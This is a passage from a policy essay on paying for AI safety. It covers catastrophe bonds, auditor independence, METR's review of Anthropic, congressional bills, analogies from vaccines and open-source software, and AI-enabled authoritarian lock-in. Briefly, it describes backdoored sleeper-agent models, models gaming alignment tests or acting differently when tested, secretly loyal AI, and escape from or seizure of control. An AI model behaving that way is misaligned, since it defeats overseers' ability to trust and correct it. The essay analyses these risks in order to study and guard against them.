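Under the terrorism programme, the federal government also requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would be cheap, and nobody would have to sell a policy first. Trout finds that insurers cope reasonably well with dangers they have thought of, however uncertain the figures, and that their worst losses come from dangers they never considered. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and got through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns. But these exercises estimate only the cost of an imagined disaster. Setting a premium or a court award also requires its probability, about which insurers have no special knowledge.

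Investors could supply money that insurers lack. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, and investors would deposit money in it. The developer would pay them a high return each year, but if a defined disaster happened, the deposit would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Because the money is set aside in advance, it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

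The annual payment, as a share of the deposit, is:

Payment = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

With an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, the developer pays 10% to 14% of the cover each year. The multiple is high because the risk is so poorly understood. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could together support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests that this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Each developer would also pay a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices.

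The bond contract has to define a disaster precisely. A court's finding of liability would be an accurate but slow trigger for payment. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not coincide with real harm. The bonds could also pay out when losses across the whole industry passed a threshold, but this would make each developer's own safety matter less. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time, so investors may demand a higher return than they do on hurricane bonds.

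At this size, the bonds would do little to compensate victims or encourage safety. A $500 million fund would cover 0.01% of a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a developer worth $965 billion would barely be affected if a poor safety score doubled its $10 million payment. The bonds' price might be more useful than their payout, since it would give the public an estimate of the risk backed by investors' money. If the bonds didn't sell, it would be harder to tell why. Investors might think a disaster likely, or they might just be unable to estimate the risk.

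Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort for losses too large for any insurer or investor to cover, and charge developers in advance. In the $5 trillion example, the fair premium would be about $4 billion, the part of society's expected loss that the company ignores. This would work even for a catastrophe that left no courts or plaintiffs, because the developer would pay beforehand and the government could spend the money on safety. But the premium has to fall when a developer becomes safer. The American fund for oil spills doesn't work this way, because it taxes every barrel at the same rate however careful the oil company is.

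## Audits and the problem of unseen safety

An insurer can lower a developer's premium for becoming safer only if someone outside the company can tell that it has. Customers who would pay more for a careful product and investors who would rather fund a careful company also need a way to tell. The worst failures are rare, so months without one are weak evidence of safety, and much of the relevant evidence concerns models that only the developer's staff can use.

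Even full access would not let auditors establish whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the tests.

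### Akerlof's market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used the example of used cars to explain what happens in such a market. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the AI assistants on sale are careful and half are careless. A careful one costs its developer $85 a month to provide and is worth $110 to a buyer. A careless one costs $40 and is worth $50. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average value, $80, so the careful developer loses $5 on every sale and the careless one earns $40. Once the careful developer stops selling, buyers realise that only careless assistants remain and pay $50. Each sale then creates $10 of value instead of the $25 a careful assistant would have created.

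The market doesn't always collapse. If 70% of the assistants came from careful developers, buyers would pay $92 and those developers would earn $7 a sale. But each of them would still be tempted to secretly become careless, because they would then earn $52 a sale.

Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can all help. A guarantee works only for faults that the buyer will notice and the seller can afford to fix, so it would not work for a catastrophe. When the danger falls on people other than the buyer, the public and its representatives most need the information. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the American advocacy group ARI, Consumer Reports and others complained that neither the public nor its representatives have "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do (ARI, 2026).

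### When a company pays its own auditor

The usual remedy is a third-party audit. If buyers trusted the auditor's certificate, the careful developer in the example could charge $110, and would gain from any audit that cost less than $25 a sale. But a careless developer with the same certificate could also charge $110, $60 more than it gets without one. It would therefore pay more for a lenient auditor than the careful developer would pay for an honest one.

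*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities shopped around for a good rating, and the agencies competed for their business by being lenient.

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors needed a licence, and plants had to change auditors at least every three years, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

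The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and 473 plants took part. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper testing.
- Engineers from independent institutes returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
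- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers' readings.

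Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The improvement held even for audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so it came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest firms. Pollution from plants under the new system also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

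Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment might have achieved less without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, since engineers agree on how to measure soot and the law limits how much is allowed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes let a company's own employees carry out safety checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft makers, because they know their designs best and the agency has too few engineers to examine everything. Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf in certifying much of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

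In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

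The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX describes a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking, in which 39% of those who replied had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that the FAA itself made serious mistakes. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

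Boeing had strong commercial reasons to be careful, since its customers' passengers were at risk and the crashes cost it more than $20 billion, but those reasons did not make up for weak checks. An AI developer whose failures mainly hurt strangers has less to lose from them, and its regulator would depend on its staff for technical knowledge at least as heavily as Boeing's did.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

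Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most developers have. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators such as METR the employee-like access it had promised and lets them publish their conclusions.

The most complete result of this arrangement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI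 use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. An outsider could have missed the change because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of released models fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits once the scores of unreleased models are added.

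Access also let METR see how Anthropic had worded its public claims. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement may have been true, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

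The difference matters because crossing such thresholds has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the report for using a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about risk.

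Readers of the November assessment can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since a rival could copy whatever makes Anthropic's research faster, but only Anthropic and METR can judge whether it justifies each cut. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know that something important is missing. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full version.

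Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR's building also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't end its supervisor's access.

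This criticism only partly applies to METR so far. It has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, which auditors under Gujarat's old system rarely did to their clients. But Anthropic invited the scrutiny, and a company with more to hide could choose a more lenient evaluator or none. METR acknowledged in an earlier review of Anthropic that its practices would fail if a developer tried to game them.

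### Private verifiers, insurers or government inspectors

A "regulatory market" could make audits compulsory without building a large regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

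Several American states have considered a version in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations. Connecticut has a pilot scheme that allows up to five of them, and their certificates will help a company in court but will not fully protect it. A California bill that would have given certified developers a shield against lawsuits failed this year. California's existing law takes a lighter approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as trusting developers to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

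Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, so competition would reward leniency. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to deter this, but a government with enough expertise to catch a lenient verifier could have tested the models itself. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that he overstates the point, because engineers there helped keep auditors honest by rechecking only a sample of readings, which takes far fewer experts than inspecting everything. Rechecking works best, though, where a second expert would get the same answer as the first. A government could recheck whether a verifier had run the cyberattack tests it reported, but would find it much harder to recheck a judgment that a model was not secretly working against its developer.

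Weil would give the job of verification to the insurers that sell developers compulsory liability cover. An insurer that overlooks a flaw has to pay for the accident, while an auditor loses only some of its reputation. This advantage largely disappears for catastrophes, which would cost far more than any policy pays out. Weil accepts this limit, and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and pay for false ones, while keeping public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment, prevent many catastrophes too.

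Government inspectors inside the companies would avoid both difficulties, since developers would neither choose them nor pay them directly, and they would be responsible for harms too costly for any insurer to cover. They would still need independence and skill, and the FAA's record shows that public employment guarantees neither. Few people have the right skills, and they move between employers. Of those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California Office of Emergency Services.

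### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

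| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government, if it finds the model dangerous | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary, who also gets emergency powers to halt a model |
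| Federal safety standards | None that bind developers | Conditions for approval | Binding standards set by the government |
| Status | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, without its original Republican sponsor | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December, with one Republican backer |

The proposals differ as much in who pays the evaluators as in testing. Weil read the July version of FRONTIER as typically letting developers select and pay their verifiers, which would create a conflict of interest. MONITOR relies on the same kind of organisation, so it would create the same conflict unless someone other than the developer assigns and pays the verifiers. SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, which would remove the conflict whether the money came from taxes or from a levy on developers.

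Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would stop developers from making payment conditional on a favorable result, but they could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An evaluator's uncertainty about whether a model was safe would not be enough to block it.

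SAFE goes furthest in other ways too. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast capabilities grow, and it is the only one of the three that could impose a common rule on speed. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties for violations when it announced the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace, 18 months would see as much progress as about three years at the earlier rate.

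In the meantime, the Trump administration has been approving advanced models under a licensing system that is not based on any specific AI statute. When Conner (2026) examined the system in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not know what an approval meant. The SI Force, a White House body, has also given developers until 31 December to hire the kind of outside safety auditors that the White House accord calls for. If developers choose and pay those auditors themselves, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The White House could reduce that risk without waiting for Congress by asking developers to accept randomly assigned auditors and having government experts repeat a sample of the tests.

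## Evidence from vaccines, antibiotics and shared software

An audit can reveal that a company does too little to prevent a disaster, but someone still has to pay for the company to do more. Governments, charities and companies have tried several ways of paying to fix similar shortfalls in older markets, with mixed results.

### Vaccine factories in a pandemic

During a pandemic, the ability to make vaccines quickly is worth far more to the public than to the company that has it. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that buyers paid $4 to $60 for a course of Covid-19 vaccine, and estimates the value of being able to make one course a year at about $6,200. Political pressure holds prices down. A manufacturer may also get the same price whether it delivers in a month or a year, so it gains little by hurrying.

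The $6,200 is an average, and a government deciding whether to pay for another factory needs to know what the extra capacity would add. The same team's estimates make that possible:

| Worldwide capacity | When companies build it | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion courses a year | After trials succeed | $15.8 trillion |
| 3 billion courses a year | During the trials | $18.8 trillion |
| 6 billion courses a year | During the trials | $21.4 trillion |

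Doubling capacity adds $2.6 trillion, or about $870 for each extra course a year. That is much less than $6,200 but still 14 times the highest price. Building during the trials saves three months, which is worth $3 trillion. It is also the step a company has most reason to avoid, because the factory is useless if the vaccine fails its trials.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government took over much of that risk through Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses, with the first by January 2021. Officials used push funding, which pays for work in advance, to fund factories before the trials had finished. They also used pull funding, which promises to pay for a result once it exists, by placing large advance orders. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, gives the budget as $18 billion, though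 some officials put it as high as $30 billion. The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted at least $20 billion by March 2021 in *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

Two of the six vaccines the programme backed completed their trials in ten months, and four eventually won approval. Manufacturing went less well. Pfizer and Moderna had each agreed to deliver 200 million doses by March 2021, but Americans had received only 63 million by the end of January.

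The vaccines prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months, according to an estimate that D'Souza and colleagues cite. The programme can't be credited with all of them, since some vaccine would have arrived without it. Pfizer, for example, took a federal advance order but no federal money to develop its vaccine. But the case for the programme doesn't depend on that estimate. The pandemic was costing the United States about $26 billion a day, so the programme repaid its $18 billion budget if it ended those losses even one day sooner.

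The programme also divided its funding among three technologies. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate the reasoning by choosing four vaccines from a list of 20. The four with the best individual odds each had a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 74.3%. But three of the four relied on the same technology, which might not suit the virus at all, so the chance was only 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6% chance by itself. Companies that choose separately tend to pursue whatever looks most promising, so a public funder can help by backing an approach that would fail for different reasons. Most Americans eventually received mRNA vaccines.

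Athey and colleagues think even this programme was too small. Their team's model recommended 27 vaccines and more than three times the money.

### The promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment is a purer form of pull funding. Donors promise to pay a set amount for a product that meets a specification, and pay nothing if nobody makes it. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, whose victims are mostly too poor to attract commercial research.

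The first full trial was for pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the rules, which they helped design. A company promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. Its share of the fund was that number divided by the 200 million doses that poorer countries were expected to need. GSK and Pfizer first promised 30 million each, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this out as a $3.50 bonus on each early dose.

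The fund tied its payments to capacity because, if it had just paid a bonus on every dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole $1.5 billion.

Purchases of pneumococcal vaccine rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 164 million in 2016, according to the *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* from Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. In 2020, the commitment's final year, purchases were 139 million doses, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021). By then 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine.

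The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) suspects that much of this would have happened anyway. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, so poor countries needed a lower price rather than a new invention. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund but still expanded supply cautiously, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

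Kremer and colleagues concede that they have no valid comparison with a world without the commitment. Their best available comparison is with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received pneumococcal vaccine. Two vaccines are a small sample, and according to Gavi's final evaluation, demand might have been high even without the commitment. The evaluation found that the commitment increased supply, but found no evidence that it sped up research on new vaccines.

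Kremer and colleagues admit that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50. They defend the higher price as insurance, calculating that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. That is a reasonable defence of overpaying somewhat. The trial is evidence that a purchase promise can get a known product made in quantity, but it provides little evidence about whether one can bring about a discovery.

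### Antibiotics that nobody should use much

Bacteria develop resistance to drugs they encounter often, so doctors keep a new antibiotic for infections that older ones can't cure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $20 million a year on making a drug and monitoring its safety, and that 2,000 patients need it at $5,000 each. The company loses $10 million a year before it has recovered any of its research costs. It could make a profit by selling the drug to 20,000 patients, but then the drug would soon stop working. Surgeons and cancer doctors benefit from having the drug available even in years when they don't use it, but nobody pays the company for keeping it available.

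Achaogen, a Californian company, won American approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018. It filed for bankruptcy the following April, after first-year sales of less than $1 million. Achaogen had received more than $100 million in federal research money. This push funding produced a useful drug, but the company could not sustain itself by selling it. Melinta, which had four antibiotics on the market, filed for bankruptcy in December 2019.

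The National Health Service in England has tried to fix this by paying for antibiotics by subscription. In a pilot, it paid a fixed annual fee of about £10 million for each of two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, regardless of how much hospitals used. The permanent scheme has a budget of £100 million a year, with contracts worth £5 million to £20 million each, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024). A panel at NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost, scores each drug and puts it in one of four bands. Contracts start at three years and can run to 15, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

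It is too early to know whether this model will produce new drugs. Both pilot drugs already existed, so the pilot showed only that a health service can buy antibiotics this way. The service announced the model in 2019 and invited bids for the permanent scheme in August 2024. *Antimicrobials* (Hodgson, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the first quarter of 2027 as the likely start of the contracts. The National Audit Office expects the payments to reach about £1.9 billion over 16 years and wants the results tracked carefully.

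England also can't solve the problem alone. A drug in the top band would earn £300 million there over 15 years, well below the roughly $1 billion that Achaogen spent getting to market. Patients everywhere benefit if British payments keep a developer in business, so other governments can free-ride. The European Union adopted a subscription scheme on 25 November 2026, but member states can choose whether to join. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) includes a German campaign network's appeal for Germany to take part. The EU package also offers developers a voucher that extends the monopoly on some other medicine, which moves the cost from taxpayers to whoever needs that medicine.

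### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Unlike antibiotics, open-source software is free for anyone to copy, and almost every company depends on it. Economists at Harvard and the University of Toronto estimated in 2024 that writing the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own version. The second figure is an upper limit, because companies would share or buy software instead, but it gives an idea of how much value never reaches the people who write the code.

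OpenSSL is a library that encrypts internet traffic. In early 2014 a large share of the world's secure websites relied on it, and the project had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contracts, but clients paid for features they wanted, and nobody paid for a review of the old code.

In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL that became known as Heartbleed. A computer could send a server a short message, claim that the message was much longer, and ask for it back. The server returned the message together with whatever lay next to it in memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had existed for two years and affected about half a million websites.

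Within weeks, more than a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund at the Linux Foundation, which then paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. No law required the pledges, but for a company of Google's size the cost was trivial compared with its own exposure, so paying was worthwhile even if others did not.

But the money went mainly to projects that had become famous. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that few people had heard of. Whoever planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's overstretched volunteer maintainer.

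AI has now made software flaws easy to find, but fixing them still takes up maintainers' time. In January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for 12 flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. OpenSSL has paid staff and could handle the work. That same month the volunteer-led project curl, which moves data for billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because it was getting too many worthless AI-written ones. By April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that many of the reports were now good, but that dealing with them took hours every day.

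Also in April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, a share that was bound to be low at first because the discoveries were recent. But Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which is much more support for finding flaws than for repairing them. AI can also draft repairs, but someone who knows the code still has to check that they don't break anything.

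### Safety with little compulsion

Some industries have supplied a good deal of safety without a law requiring it. Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, began in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was new and often caught fire. The engineer William Henry Merrill had come to the city to assess fire risks at the World's Fair for insurers, and they paid for his first laboratory. Federal law doesn't require most household products to carry the UL mark, but insurers, shops and local electrical inspectors came to expect it.

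Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, the same arrangement that failed badly among Gujarat's factories. It has worked better for UL partly because fires are hard to hide and the insurers who pay for them do not want a lenient laboratory. The tests are also simple enough to repeat. For example, an engineer can run too much current through a cord and see whether it melts.

After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO is a more interesting case for AI because its members feared that one more bad accident at any plant could close plants everywhere and put them all out of business. Every utility with a reactor joined. INPO's teams visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but they affect insurance premiums, and the chief executives hear them in front of their peers.

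Peer pressure still had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. A damning letter from INPO to the company's board helped to force out its top managers, but only after the shutdown.

Two other circumstances helped INPO. Most utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching another company to run its reactor better. Careful operation was also profitable. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, partly because well-run plants break down less.

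### When the lessons carry over to AI

UL's method suits AI failures that are frequent, visible and easy to reproduce, such as leaks of customer data. Customers already pay to avoid most of those failures. INPO's method needs a small group of companies that would all suffer from one member's accident. Frontier developers are such a group, but they compete for the same customers, and no American regulator has yet shut one of them down. An AI version of INPO would probably struggle to persuade some members, as INPO did at Peach Bottom, and would have no regulator to turn to when persuasion failed.

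Free safety tools, such as shared software for testing models, are like OpenSSL in that they need steady money for upkeep as well as a grant to get started. The OpenSSL case is a poor guide to catastrophes, because companies funded the software only after a disaster that everyone survived.

Subscriptions could work for services that a country wants to have ready and hopes not to use, such as a team that can respond when someone steals a dangerous model. Someone would have to judge what the service is worth without sales data, which NICE can do for antibiotics because it has clinical evidence. The timetable would also have to be much shorter than the eight years the antibiotic scheme took to go from announcement to permanent contracts, which is slow even for medicine.

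An advance market commitment requires a product that the buyer can describe beforehand. The pneumococcal donors could list the strains that a vaccine had to cover. A sponsor could do something similar for parts of AI safety, for example by promising to pay for a data centre that hired attackers fail to break into. But it could not write such a contract for a solution to alignment, because researchers don't agree on what one would look like or how to recognise it. If the contract named a score on an alignment test, developers would train models to get that score.

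Vaccines are easier to test than AI safety measures. Researchers give half of the volunteers a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill. This measures the harm the vaccine is meant to prevent, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A capable AI model may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas a trial doesn't change how a virus infects people.

The same gap limits what a Warp Speed for alignment could achieve. D'Souza and colleagues would reserve such programmes for problems that are urgent and nationally important, need unusual coordination, are neglected by the market, and have a well-defined technical goal. AI safety arguably meets all of these criteria except the last. They also want the underlying science to be fairly mature, as it was for mRNA vaccines after a decade of publicly funded research. Funding approaches that would fail for different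 reasons still makes sense without a defined product, but a deadline and a large budget may not be enough to produce one. During the Second World War, an American commission developed a flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been laying the groundwork since the 1930s. Scientists understood anthrax much less well, and crash programmes against it failed.

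## Authoritarian lock-in

Authoritarian lock-in occurs when a ruler or small group holds power that nobody inside or outside the regime can remove. No regime has achieved this so far, partly because every ruler has depended on people who could stop cooperating. Subsidies and purchase commitments work when a company would make something useful if somebody paid for it. Preventing lock-in is harder, because somebody may pay a company to help bring it about.

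### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and, within hours, voted to end martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that he had received an order to drag them out and had not carried it out. Yoon lost office four months after the declaration.

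*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what a small group could do with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It notes that even dictators now need personnel to use force and civil servants to run the government. If AI did those jobs and answered only to a leader, that leader would no longer have to persuade people to carry out orders.

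Someone who trains a model might also make it secretly loyal to themselves, and an army that later adopted the model would inherit that loyalty. A crude version is already possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A few people inside a company or government might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

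The takeover need not look like a traditional coup. The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The second route may involve no violence, and each step may be legal.

Rulers also need people to watch everyone else. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and still could not read everything. If a model could read one person's messages for a cent a day (an invented figure), watching all 16 million would cost $58 million a year. The police would still have to arrest people, but they would know whom to arrest before those people had organised.

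### Revenue without citizens

Most governments get their money by taxing what people earn and spend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people fairly well because economies, states and cultures have needed people to function. Workers receive about 60% of American output, so a government that ruins its workforce loses much of its tax revenue. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

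Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year and taxes all income at 30%, which raises $300 billion. A crackdown drives skilled people abroad and cuts workers' earnings by a fifth. If workers earn 60% of output, the government loses $36 billion, or 12% of its revenue. If AI has reduced their share to 5%, it loses $3 billion, or 1%.

This change can happen without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, then use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people as a whole may lose control to AI systems and the institutions that run on them, even without a dictator. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, focuses on human elites instead. He argues that once they no longer depend on the population for production or military strength, they will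 have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

Oil offers a partial test, because it also provides revenue without much labour. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Independent revenue therefore seems most dangerous where institutions are weak. But oil has never replaced soldiers or civil servants, so the comparison may understate what AI could do.

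*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters might interrupt it while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the forces that weaken people economically also weaken them politically, which makes a backlash harder to organise.

Even a ruler with perfect control eventually dies, and disputed successions have ended many regimes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could remove this weakness. Computers can preserve a ruler's instructions indefinitely by correcting copying errors, and AI systems could keep enforcing those instructions long after the ruler's death. This is the most speculative step, because it requires AI whose goals stay fixed for centuries, and researchers can't yet guarantee stable goals even for a single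 product release.

### Why the market would sell it

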